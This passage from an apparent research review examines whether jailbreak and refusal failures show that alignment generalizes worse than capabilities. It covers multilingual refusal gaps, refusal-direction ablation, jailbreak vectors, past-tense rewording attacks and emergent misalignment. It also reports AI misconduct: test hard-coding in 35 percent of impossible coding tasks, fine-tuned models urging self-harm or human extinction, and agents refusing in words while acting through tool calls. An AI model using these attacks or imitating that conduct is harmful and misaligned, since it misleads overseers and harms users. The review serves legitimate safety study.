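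In Swahili, Qwen partly fails to recognize harm and partly fails to act on it. On a scale where chance is 0 and Qwen's English score is 100, its recognition of harm falls by about 13 percent in Hindi, 42 percent in Swahili and 88 percent in Amharic. Its refusals fall by 26, 74 and 95 percent relative to English. The two scales aren't equivalent, and the studies used different requests, but refusal falls further than recognition in all three languages.

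The lower AUC figures call for some caution because Balani and Panda used a small translation program, and a bad translation can erase the detail that makes a harmful-sounding question innocent. They checked for this by translating the requests back into English. The meaning was preserved about equally well in Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, but recognition fell far more in Telugu than in the other two, so bad translation probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Their description of the data also mistakenly calls the 200 prompts labeled harmful "safe requests". This is probably a slip in the writing, since their totals match the benchmark they used, XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones.

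A classifier fitted to English can also fail in Amharic when the model does represent harm in Amharic, but along a different direction. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) avoided this problem by fitting a separate classifier in each of 18 languages. They also paired every harmful request with a harmless one of nearly the same wording, structure and length, so that the classifiers could not use these features to tell them apart.

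In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the AUC stayed at 0.85 or above in the three small models tested, even where refusal had mostly disappeared. Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 96 percent of harmful requests in Swahili, although its activations still distinguished them from their twins. But in Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell toward chance in the models' later layers, so any information about harm in the earlier layers was mostly gone by the time the model produced an answer.

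So the case for a failure to act is strongest in languages that a model handles fairly well but probably had little safety training in. In the languages it knows least, both explanations apply, so a failure to refuse is weaker evidence that alignment generalizes less far than capabilities. The total drop in refusals across all these languages should therefore not be treated as one measure of misalignment.

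### Does refusal work the same way in every language?

The mechanism behind refusal may carry over to other languages even when refusal itself fails. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed a refusal direction from English requests and removed it while models processed requests in 13 other languages. The models then complied with harmful requests far more often in all 13. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90 percent in most cases.

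These models apparently have one refusal mechanism that many languages share. If each language had its own, a direction from Thai should have had little effect in German. This sharing is a form of generalization that attack success rates don't reveal, and it favors the optimists' view. Training that taught refusal mainly in English would have built a mechanism that also works in Thai, provided that a Thai request activates it strongly enough.

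Yoruba was the exception. With its refusal direction intact, Llama-3.1-8B answered 82.9 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 1.9 percent in English. Adding the English refusal direction made most models refuse nearly everything in most languages, but Gemma still answered 28 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba, down from 58 percent.

Wang and colleagues attribute failures like these to harmful and harmless requests forming less distinct clusters outside English, but their own figures fit this explanation poorly. They measured separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when clusters are tighter and further apart. In Llama, German scored lower than Yoruba (0.22 versus 0.32), yet Llama answered only 3.5 percent of harmful requests in German. A drop in the scores of both kinds of request, as Aziz and colleagues found, can explain how a model separates them and still refuses neither.

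In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested the universality claim on Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The unmodified model answered 24.7 percent of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9 percent in Bashkir and 92.0 percent in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction reduced the rate to about 1 percent in Belarusian, but only to 41 percent in Bashkir and 43 percent in Tajik.

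The results of the reverse test varied more by language. Removing the Belarusian direction made the model answer 93 percent of harmful requests in English, so the two languages evidently share a mechanism. Removing the Tajik direction raised the English figure only to 33 percent, and removing the Bashkir one left it almost unchanged at about 6 percent. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, and that a language in which the model rarely refuses doesn't yield a usable direction.

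This may partly reflect how she looked for the direction. She used the same layer for every language, but the Bashkir signal resembled the English one most in later layers. Her attempts to remove refusals in Bashkir and Tajik are also hard to interpret, because the model already answers 90 percent of harmful requests in those languages and has few refusals left to remove. Her sample is one model and three new languages, and she checked the Bashkir translations using her knowledge of Russian and Turkish. Still, refusals could have risen a lot in both languages, and adding the direction only partly worked, much as in Yoruba.

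It is also unclear what any of these directions measure. Aziz and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both subtract harmless averages from harmful ones, but the first group calls the result a harmfulness direction and the second calls it a refusal direction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models represent harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal mainly at the tokens after it, which mark the end of the user's turn.

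Aziz and colleagues took their readings at the final token, after the instruction, so their score may partly measure a refusal that was too weak to take effect. That would still be a failure to act, but it would weaken the claim that the model recognized the harm and did nothing about it. It would also mean that refusal training had partly generalized.

### Do other jailbreaks make requests look harmless?

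Translation preserves a request's content, but many jailbreaks surround the request with a role play or a list of rules. When such an attack works through competing objectives, the model should still recognize the harm, because its safety training covers the input. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) found that models usually recognize the harm less strongly under these attacks.

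Researchers studied 26 types of jailbreak in seven open chat models. For each effective type, they computed a jailbreak vector by averaging the difference between a model's activations on requests with the attack and on the same requests without it. They also measured how closely activations matched a direction associated with harmfulness. In most of the models, effective jailbreaks lowered this match at the end of the request, so the model represented the request as less harmful than it would have without the attack.

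The jailbreak vectors also resembled each other, even when the attacks looked nothing alike. Subtracting the vector for one type of attack usually made the model refuse the other types again. On Qwen1.5-14B, attacks that had all succeeded then worked less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent after subtracting a random vector of the same size. Many types of attack may therefore share a cause.

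Lower perceived harm is only part of that cause. The attacks that reduced it most were not the most successful ones. A poetry-based attack was among those that reduced it most, but worked on only 33 percent of requests to Vicuna 13B, whereas a role play that reduced it less worked on 97 percent. Ball and colleagues also removed the harmfulness component from their vectors and tried again to block the attacks. On Vicuna 13B, the share of attacks that still got through rose from 2 to 48 percent, so much of the blocking had depended on that component. On another model, MPT 7B, the share rose only from 5 to 7 percent.

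These results favor the recognition account for a large group of attacks, but they provide little evidence about coverage gaps. Ball and colleagues left out encodings, and the one translation they tried, into Italian, mostly failed as a jailbreak. They also measured harmfulness mainly at the end of the instruction, where the measurement may already reflect the model's decision to refuse. When they averaged over the whole request instead, the drop in measured harmfulness was smaller in most models.

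Other jailbreaks leave the model's recognition of harm more intact. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that certain attacks suppress the refusal signal without fully reversing the model's internal judgment of harm. *HARC* (2026) found the same split between harmfulness and refusal in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions differ most in the late layers, so an input can activate one without the other. Whether a jailbroken model recognizes that it is doing harm therefore depends on the attack and the model, and Andréoletti's premise holds for only some jailbreaks.

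*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* tested 33 attacks on 20 open models and found that attacks using a persona transfer from one model to another far more often than those using a cipher. Its explanation for transfer relies on the same training experiment as *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity*, so it isn't independent support for that paper's result.

The finding that ciphers transfer poorly between models is new, and it fits the idea that natural-language attacks exploit something most models have in common. There is also a simpler explanation: a cipher can't jailbreak a model that can't read it, and GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read Base64. Persona attacks use plain language, which every chat model can follow. So the poor transfer of ciphers shows only that the coverage gaps from encodings depend on what each model can decode, not that they are unimportant.

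### Is a missed threshold a wrong goal?

In languages such as Hindi, and to a lesser extent Swahili, models' knowledge of harm generalizes further than their refusals. Millidge would expect the knowledge to carry over, and Soares would expect it not to be enough to make the model refuse, so the result fits both views. It counts only against the view that knowing about harm is enough to make a model avoid it.

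The least-resourced languages give less support to either Millidge or Soares. Millidge would hope that a model's knowledge of harm carries over to these languages, and Soares expects its competence to outlast its alignment. But when a model can hardly tell a harmful request from an innocent one in Amharic, neither the knowledge nor the competence has carried over.

In most of the evidence from translated requests, refusal seems to fail because the model's signal for harm is too weak, not because the model learned to detect the wrong thing. When a model's harmfulness scores are too low in Swahili, strengthening that signal makes it refuse, as its developers wanted. The player in CoinRun, by contrast, had learned the wrong goal, which was to run to the end of the level. Making it respond more strongly to what it had learned would only have sent it there more reliably.

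Qwen often answered harmful requests even after the researchers had identified the harm and strengthened the harm signal, and nobody has explained why. If the cause is a missing link between recognizing harm and refusing, that would be more serious than a badly set threshold, but it still wouldn't mean that the model was pursuing a harmful aim.

Adjusting a threshold can also require examples of the new kind of input, as it did for Llama. Any developer could collect 64 examples per language, but they would first have to know that the gap exists. Soares is concerned about situations that nobody has thought to test.

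## Is refusal too narrow a behavior to stand for alignment?

People want an aligned system to do much more than refuse harmful requests. It should also tell the truth, follow instructions, keep to its permissions and accept correction. Someone could therefore agree that every coverage gap measured so far is real and still deny that the gaps show much about alignment.

Companies also consider customers and their own reputations, as well as danger, when they choose what their models refuse. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* complains that so-called alignment research is solving the old problem of building a product people will pay for. If one company forbids erotic fiction and another sells it, getting a model to write the same story is a jailbreak only at the first. Even governments can find it hard to decide what counts as a jailbreak. According to the security expert Kate Moussouris,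 quoted in Willison (2026), the suspected jailbreak that took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 was essentially a request to fix code.

A jailbroken model is also doing what its user asked. The user wanted a harmful answer and worked to get it, and the model need not have any aims of its own for this to happen. On this view, jailbreaks are a form of misuse and have little to do with whether an AI will someday pursue the wrong goal.

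### Whose wishes count?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope took this position in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", arguing that jailbreaks can't show that AI is hard to control because a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling an AI. Developers control a model by training it, users control it by prompting it, and the model tends to follow whoever influenced it last.

The researcher Sam Marks disagreed in a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He described a developer who wants a model never to say anything racist, whatever the input, and a user who gets it to do so with a little pressure. Marks granted that the user had succeeded at alignment, but said the developer had still failed. He suspected that the failure came partly from a tendency left over from pretraining, such as producing plausible web text, and he considered removing such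 tendencies part of alignment. Another commenter defended the essay, arguing that a human has to carry out the jailbreak, so some human is still in control.

Belrose and Pope have a point about AI takeover, since a model that obeys the last person to prompt it has not escaped human control, although it may be dangerous in other ways. But their argument doesn't show that the developer's training carried over to new inputs. It also fits poorly with ordinary gaps in what that training covered. For example, a Yoruba speaker who asks a harmful question in her own language isn't using a control technique to override the developer's.

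*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* grants that people use jailbreaks to argue that AI is hard to control, but says "this is not an argument of the x-risk community", meaning people who worry that AI could cause human extinction. That is no longer true of the whole community, since MIRI's memo lists jailbreaks as an early warning sign.

People who call refusal a matter of company policy can also appeal to Paul Christiano's *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), which appeared shortly after ChatGPT. Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designer wants. What the designer wants is a separate question, so different developers could use the same techniques to permit sexual content or to forbid it. He worried that if companies presented very cautious, inoffensive chatbots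 as alignment successes, people annoyed by them would turn against alignment research, including work meant to prevent catastrophe. Casper shared this worry in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications* but objected to treating work on existential safety as separate from work on near-term applications.

Christiano's distinction helps the objection less than it might seem. His examples of misalignment in existing systems include helping users break the law when the company would prefer otherwise. A company may have foolish reasons for wanting its model to refuse a request, but if a jailbreak gets the model to comply, the model has still failed to do what the company wanted. *ChatGPT's misalignment isn't what you think* divides the problem similarly. It separates what is good for humanity, what OpenAI tried to do and what OpenAI managed to do, and counts only the gap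 between the last two as an alignment failure.

So a jailbreak is a failure of alignment by the developer's standard, even when the developer's policy is silly. But the misuse objection is partly right, because a failure that occurs only when a user asks for harm provides little evidence about what the model would try to do unasked. Christiano didn't mention refusals when a reader asked how he would judge whether GPT-4 might kill everyone. He would first test whether the model could take over if it tried. For a model that could, he would look for abrupt shifts to new kinds of reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve).

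### Another character, or a deceived one?

Commenters on *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* defended the jailbroken model in two other ways. One argued that a language model can play many characters, and that developers train only one of them, a helpful and harmless assistant, to appear by default. On this view, a role-play jailbreak makes the model simulate a different character, who answers in place of the assistant, and the assistant's values stay the same. The commenter compared asking whether a language model is aligned to asking whether the human race is left-handed, when some people are and most aren't.

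Anthropic's similar "persona selection model" treats the assistant as something like a character in a story that the language model generates. Anthropic recommends adding positive examples of AI characters to the training data, but leaves open whether the assistant is the only source of agency in the system. If something outside the character can also pursue goals, a well-behaved assistant would be less reassuring.

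The same commenter thought other jailbreaks deceive the assistant without replacing it. For example, a user claims to be grieving for a relative and to already know the dangerous information. If the story were true, answering might be kind and do no harm. In such cases the model has sound moral judgment but is far more gullible than a person would be. Another reader brought up the novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy destroys an alien planet because adults have told him the battle is a simulation.

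A skeptic replied that jailbroken models usually don't believe anything false, and that we would call a person unethical if somebody talked him into a murder he knew was wrong. The first commenter answered that moral excuses would be useless on a model that had no moral sense. Their success is therefore some evidence of a moral sense, but a model could also respond to them because people in its training text often give in when they hear a good excuse. The commenter also gave a reason for doubt, which is that paraphrasing a carefully tuned jailbreak makes it much less effective. Someone who believes a lie should still believe it when it is reworded slightly, so some of the jailbreak's effect must come from its exact wording.

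Andréoletti accepted that it makes more sense to ask whether a character is aligned than whether a whole model is. But he said the safety of the whole system is what matters.

This is the right test for anyone deciding whether to release a model, because a cyberattack harms its victim regardless of which character wrote the code. It is less convincing as an argument for inner misalignment, because separate filters can make the whole system safer without changing what the model has learned. Similarly, if an honest clerk accepts a forged check, the bank needs a better way to verify checks, but it has no reason to think the clerk wanted to rob it.

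Neither defense explains translated requests very well. A harmful question in Hindi doesn't assign the model a role or tell it a false story. Qwen's activations also separated harmful Hindi requests well from harmless ones that sounded harmful, so it is hard to argue that the language fooled it. In Amharic, the model may well misunderstand what the user wants, but nobody has deceived it. It is plausible that the assistant character is weaker in languages where developers trained it less, but that would mean the character's training has coverage gaps too.

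### How far can narrow training spread?

If a model's conduct depends on which character it plays, it matters what else can change the character. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can do this. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on nothing but insecure code. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

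Researchers call this emergent misalignment. To measure it, they usually ask the model a small set of open-ended questions and have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Under the standard thresholds, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold is meant to exclude nonsense from a model that training has damaged.

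Later experiments produced the effect with bad advice, with training that rewarded cheating on harmless tasks, and with data expressing unusual aesthetic preferences. These results are a serious problem for anyone who generalizes from refusal to post-training as a whole, because they show that post-training can affect behavior well beyond its examples. Although refusal training in English often fails to carry over to Swahili, training on insecure code can change a model's answers to questions about money and human survival.

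*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes one explanation for why training a model to write insecure code can make it harmful outside of coding. The model can learn to write insecure code by learning a rule about code or by becoming more harmful in general. Different fine-tuned models converge on a shared internal representation of general misalignment, and researchers found that this broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and fits the training data with lower error. The model already represents harmful behavior in general, so training can strengthen that representation instead of building a special rule for code.

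Other researchers have found internal features that correspond to a misaligned character, which would support the persona account. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that such explanations anthropomorphize the models, and that researchers should study the effect as ordinary generalization from data. It examines whether the training examples and the later failures were already similar to the original model. If they were, the spread from one to the other is ordinary generalization, even though it surprises people.

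*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) provides some support for this. The misalignment was broad but uneven across questions, and the model's activations on a question before the narrow training could be used to predict how aligned its answer would be afterward. So part of the pattern was already in the model before that training, which makes the effect less like a simple switch between two characters than the persona account may suggest.

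### How solid is emergent misalignment?

The effect is less widespread than the first reports implied. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently across training runs with different random seeds. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the main task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping earlier. When the training data was medical instead, early stopping prevented the spread to untruthful answers in 67 percent of cases.

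Domingues and colleagues built a more careful test. They fine-tuned eight open models once on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 models, and looked for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They used 3,202 test items, where earlier studies had often used fewer than ten questions, and excluded items on the same subject as the training data. For example, writing malware doesn't count as misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

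The controls showed almost no increase in bad behavior, which rules out fine-tuning as such, or the wording of the test questions, as the cause and shows that the content of the answers mattered. The study also found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. This fits earlier work in which insecure code led mostly to control-seeking and privacy violations, while incorrect advice led to directly harmful recommendations. A single switch from a good character to an evil one can't explain such differences.

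This design's weakness is that each model was trained only once on each dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that a model that goes wrong with one random seed may not do so with another. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about the variety of emergent misalignment than about how reliably any given model develops it.

The emergent misalignment experiments show that developers can damage alignment by accident, but they don't show that growing ability damages it. The models' conduct gets worse because they are trained on bad examples, whereas Soares's argument concerns good training that fails to last as a system becomes more capable. One can still read the results as support for Soares, since the models remain coherent, so much of their ability survives while their conduct gets worse.

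*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers an account that would support the pessimists more. It proposes that training on insecure code erodes the alignment a model acquired earlier, so older tendencies reappear. If this is right, a model's good conduct is a thin layer over what it learned in pretraining, much as critics describe refusal. The controls of Domingues and colleagues limit this account, because further training with good answers didn't erode the model's alignment. Training with bad answers still might, but it would be hard to tell from behavior alone whether the model had lost its earlier alignment or learned a bad character.

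### Does good conduct spread as well?

Whether good training spreads matters more for the broader claim. If a little training on insecure code can make a model behave worse in general, a little training on good conduct might improve its behavior just as broadly. General bad behavior was easier to learn than bad behavior limited to the training task, and the same could be true of good behavior.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tested the reverse direction by inducing misalignment and then training the models on good examples. A small number of these seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but this turned out to depend largely on the length of the responses in the training data. When the researchers equalized the lengths and kept the meaning the same, the models repeatedly became misaligned after bad examples and aligned again after good ones. Good conduct can therefore spread from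 narrow training, but in these experiments it was no more durable than bad conduct.

Training on principles is meant to teach a model reasons that apply to situations the training examples leave out. Developers give the model a written list of principles, often called a constitution, and train it to judge and revise its own behavior by them. A commenter on *Apollo Research did not find any instances of egregious misalignment* reports that this kind of character training, along with data in which the model reflects on its actions, can make it more resistant to the fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment. He is summarizing his own work, and his claim is about whether a good character survives bad training, not whether it also guides the model in unfamiliar situations.

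Tice and colleagues came closer to that test by adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining. But the documents resembled the evaluation questions, so even this result is better evidence that the effect lasts than that it generalizes widely.

*It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* argues that prompting alone seldom makes AIs behave this way. If so, traits such as honesty may be more robust than refusal in large commercial models, and the number of successful jailbreaks would make alignment look worse than it is.

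A reply in the discussion gives a counterexample from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.5. Testers gave the model programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. It cheated on 35 percent of them, even though the prompt told it not to hard-code answers to particular tests and asked it to report a task that made no sense.

This failure is better evidence about a model's aims than most jailbreaks are, because the user and the developer wanted the same thing, and nobody had deceived the model or asked it to play a character. The likely cause is that training on programming tasks rewards code that passes its tests, which would make this another case of one trained aim outweighing another. The failure shows that a trained preference for passing tests outweighed a clear instruction, but it doesn't show that this preference would grow with the model's ability.

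### Do refusals in chat carry over to actions?

Companies now use language models as agents that can search the web, run programs or send messages by issuing commands, called tool calls, to other software. An agent that declines a harmful request in conversation should also decline to carry it out through tool calls.

Experiments in 2024 found that several models that would refuse to explain how to do something harmful often did it when they had a browser or other tools. The gap varied widely between models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reportedly still refused about 85 percent of the time in one setting. Some models did better when they reasoned before acting, which suggests that part of the problem was that they didn't see where a series of harmless-looking steps would lead. That part would be a limit of ability, like Qwen's inability to tell harmful requests in Amharic from harmless ones.

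A more recent result is harder to explain this way. *Three Layers of Alignment Fracture*, a 2026 blog post, describes work by Cartagena and Teixeira, who collected 17,420 data points on models with access to tools. They found models that refused a harmful request in their text while carrying it out through a tool call. The total is a count of observations, not failures, so it doesn't show how often this happens. When it does, the model has apparently recognized enough to produce a refusal, but it carries out the request anyway.

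A model can decline a request in words and then carry it out with a tool call. Unlike a translation jailbreak, this can happen without any change to the input. Refusal training mostly rewards sentences that decline, and it may never have covered tool calls. A person trying to prevent harm would care much more about the action than about the sentence, so a model that declines and then acts has probably learned to produce refusals without learning to avoid the harm.

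This evidence supports the objection that refusal is too narrow to stand for alignment, but not in the reassuring sense that objectors usually intend. They usually mean that a model with poor refusals may be aligned in other ways, whereas the tool-call results show that a model with excellent refusals in chat may behave badly elsewhere.

The results provide less support for the claim that ability generalizes further by nature. Developers train models extensively to use tools, because customers pay for agents that work. Refusal had to carry over from chat without similar training. A fair comparison would use a kind of tool absent from both ability and refusal training, and measure how often the model used it correctly on harmless tasks and how often it declined harmful ones.

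### Is refusal unusually shallow?

Refusal has features that other trained traits lack. It conflicts with helpfulness, attackers search for ways around it, and developers can easily weaken it by accident. Studies since 2023 have found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model refuse less often.

But refusal's sensitivity to the form of a request looks fairly typical. The LessWrong topic page *Jailbreaking AIs* lists a Google DeepMind result from November 2025 in which consistency training helped limit both jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way when a prompt contains irrelevant additions. If one method helps with both problems, then honesty toward users and refusal of harm probably both fail in part because the model reacts to features of the prompt that shouldn't matter.

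Emergent misalignment spreads across topics, but it also depends on form. Domingues and colleagues report that one study found the measured rate of misalignment varies greatly with the required response format. Another found that some attempts to remove the misalignment only hid it, leaving models that passed the usual tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain contextual cues. Together with the effect of response length in *An Emergent Mirage*, these findings suggest that training can give a model a disposition that extends to many subjects but depends on the form of the prompt or answer.

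So refusal is a reasonable guide to how trained dispositions respond when the form of an input changes, but a poor guide to how far they spread across subjects. Researchers could compare refusal with emergent misalignment directly by inducing the misalignment with English examples and then asking the test questions in Swahili. If the bad behavior weakened as much as refusal does, the coverage gap would apply to trained dispositions in general, including harmful ones. That would be a problem for developers who rely on training to make models safe, but it would also be evidence against the idea of an AI that keeps the same wrong goal in every setting where it is capable.

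## Do the gaps close as developers patch them and models improve?

Developers can train a model against reported jailbreaks, and each new generation of models usually gets more safety training than the last. If this training eliminates coverage gaps, they may be weak evidence about future systems. But a developer can close one gap without making the model safer on other unfamiliar inputs. The total number of gaps could even grow as individual ones close, because more capable models understand more kinds of input.

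### Can developers close a known gap?

The clearest test of a patch involves harmful requests reworded in the past tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each one into a question about the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings per request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged any of the answers harmful. GPT-4o answered 1 percent of the direct requests and 88 percent of the reworded ones. The rate rose from 0 to 53 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0 to 27 percent for Llama-3 8B.

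Allowing 20 tries amounts to a small search, so it makes the gap look larger than a single change of tense would. Even so, one rewrite got harmful answers from GPT-4o on 57 percent of the requests. GPT-4o's figure for 20 tries also depended on the judge, falling from 88 percent to 65 percent with Llama-3 70B, whose instructions required specific harmful details.

GPT-4o also answered 61 percent of the requests when GPT-3.5 Turbo put them in the future tense, so the past tense doesn't fully explain its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 5 percent of the future-tense requests, so for Claude the past tense made most of the difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat questions about history as more innocent than questions about hypothetical future events. They saw signs of this in OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before they answer. In summaries of that reasoning,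 the models acknowledged that a request might be harmful, but they often answered anyway because it was about the past.

The researchers then tried to close the gap in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. To keep the model from learning to refuse everything, they added ordinary conversations, varying the number from about 900 to about 19,000 across training runs while keeping the number of refusals fixed.

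| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Training on a few hundred examples was enough to close the gap. (The difference between 0 and 2 percent is a single request.) The training also worked on requests it hadn't included, so the model had learned something about harmful past-tense questions in general.

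The mix that first eliminated harmful answers also greatly increased wrong refusals. The model refused 22 percent of harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. The 2 percent mix was a better compromise. With it, the model answered about as many harmful requests as Llama-3 8B but refused only 6 percent of harmless ones, compared with Llama's 19 percent. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off further. However, they measured wrong refusals on JailbreakBench's own harmless requests, so their results don't show how the repaired model would treat a student's question about a historical crime.

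"Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" suggests that the gap exists because refusal training included few past-tense examples. Fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful past-tense requests reduced the gap, which is consistent with this explanation. But the fine-tuning would also have worked if the developers had taught the model a bad rule, that questions about history are acceptable, and the fine-tuning had replaced it with a stricter one.

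Some companies have evidently closed many known gaps in their products. In the tests that *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* describes, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200. FAR.AI used only publicly documented techniques and concluded that existing engineering could have prevented the weaknesses it found. The results show that companies can block known attacks, but they don't show how much the companies changed the models, because that engineering includes separate filters as well as refusal training.

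### Does closing one gap help with others?

OpenAI's fixes before GPT-4o evidently did not protect it against requests rewritten in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested an older attack that adds a machine-generated string of text to a request. According to the Llama-3 70B judge, the older attack's success rate fell from 47 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1 percent on the newer GPT-4o, while the success rate of the past-tense attack rose from 47 percent to 65 percent.

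R2D2, a research model whose developers had trained it specifically to resist strings of near-gibberish, had the same problem. It answered 23 percent of requests when they were made directly and 98 percent when they were rewritten in the past tense. But near-gibberish has little in common with plain questions about history, so this was a demanding test of whether a fix transfers. A fix might transfer more easily from one language to another.

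In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) identified neurons that contribute to refusing harmful requests and traced how those neurons affect one another from layer to layer. English shared some of these pathways with every other language they examined. Disabling the shared pathways made the models answer many more harmful requests in other languages, while disabling random pathways had little effect.

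They then fine-tuned only the parameters on the English pathways, less than 1 percent of each model. The main version of their method used harmful requests and refusals in English and several other languages. They also tried it with English examples alone, and measured the average share of harmful requests that the models answered on two multilingual test sets:

| Model | Test set | Before training | English examples only | English and other languages |
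|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench-x | 3.80% | 1.16% | 0.19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MultiJail | 12.32% | 3.87% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench-x | 22.79% | 5.88% | 1.82% |
| Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 15.17% | 23.39% | 8.29% |

One way to measure transfer is to ask how much of the full improvement English examples achieved alone:

transfer = (rate before − rate with English only) ÷ (rate before − rate with all languages)

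For Gemma, the figure is about 73 percent on AdvBench-x and 84 percent on MultiJail, so most of the repair carried over to languages that the training hadn't included. For Qwen3, it is 81 percent on AdvBench-x but negative on MultiJail, because the model answered more harmful requests after English-only training than before.

That apparent setback may come from a mistake in the reported starting rates. Another comparison in the same paper covers two more languages and gives Qwen3 starting rates of 14.42 percent on AdvBench-x and 28.11 percent on MultiJail, nearly the reverse of the figures above. With those rates, transfer would be about 68 percent on AdvBench-x and 24 percent on MultiJail. English examples helped Qwen3 little or not at all on MultiJail, whichever starting rate is right. Miao and colleagues conclude that English data contains useful safety knowledge but that a model can't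 reliably apply it in other languages without examples in those languages.

The researchers also trained Gemma on every language except one and tested it on the missing language, repeating this for Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali. The average rate of harmful answers in the missing language fell from 3.66 to 0.66 percent on AdvBench-x and from 10.10 to 3.87 percent on MultiJail. This suggests that many of Gemma's language gaps have a common cause, and that a developer doesn't need refusal examples in every language to reduce them. The smallest relative improvement was for Afrikaans on MultiJail, where the rate fell from 4.44 to 2.86 percent. The paper reports this test only for Gemma, which had already benefited from English examples alone.

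These repairs did not make the models refuse indiscriminately. After training on all languages, Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly fewer of the XSTest requests, which sound harmful but are harmless. Qwen3's refusal rate on them rose from 1.6 to 5.6 percent. That is still far below the 22 percent in the past-tense experiment, though the two studies used different harmless requests.

Transfer is probably easier between languages than between unrelated attacks, because a translated request keeps its meaning and the model refuses through much of the same mechanism in each language. Attackers can also combine methods. In an April 2026 experiment on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, techniques succeeded 14.3 percent of the time when used alone and 71.4 percent when combined.

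A company can apparently defend a commercial model against many known attacks while experts continue to find new ones. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 states that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI's basic search of public techniques later found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol.

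Patches to an ability can also transfer poorly, at least when an attacker is searching for remaining weaknesses. After researchers trained the Go program KataGo against certain attackers, it beat those attackers but still lost to new ones. Poor transfer therefore doesn't have to be a weakness of alignment in particular.

### Do better models have fewer gaps?

Wei and colleagues predicted in 2023 that scaling alone would not solve the problem. Larger models would still have competing objectives, because the conflict comes from what training rewards. Scaling could also worsen mismatched generalization unless developers extended safety training to match, because each new language or encoding a model learns to read is another in which its refusals can fail. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

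Wei and colleagues' prediction is about how many kinds of input have gaps, but most later studies measure how often a model gives harmful answers on a fixed set of tests. A better model could have gaps in more kinds of input and still answer fewer harmful requests overall, so a falling attack success rate would not disprove the prediction.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another to study how success rates change. They first fine-tuned 22 models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals, since a safety-trained model would often decline to write attacks. They then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker used up to four methods that imitate human persuasion and trickery, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests.

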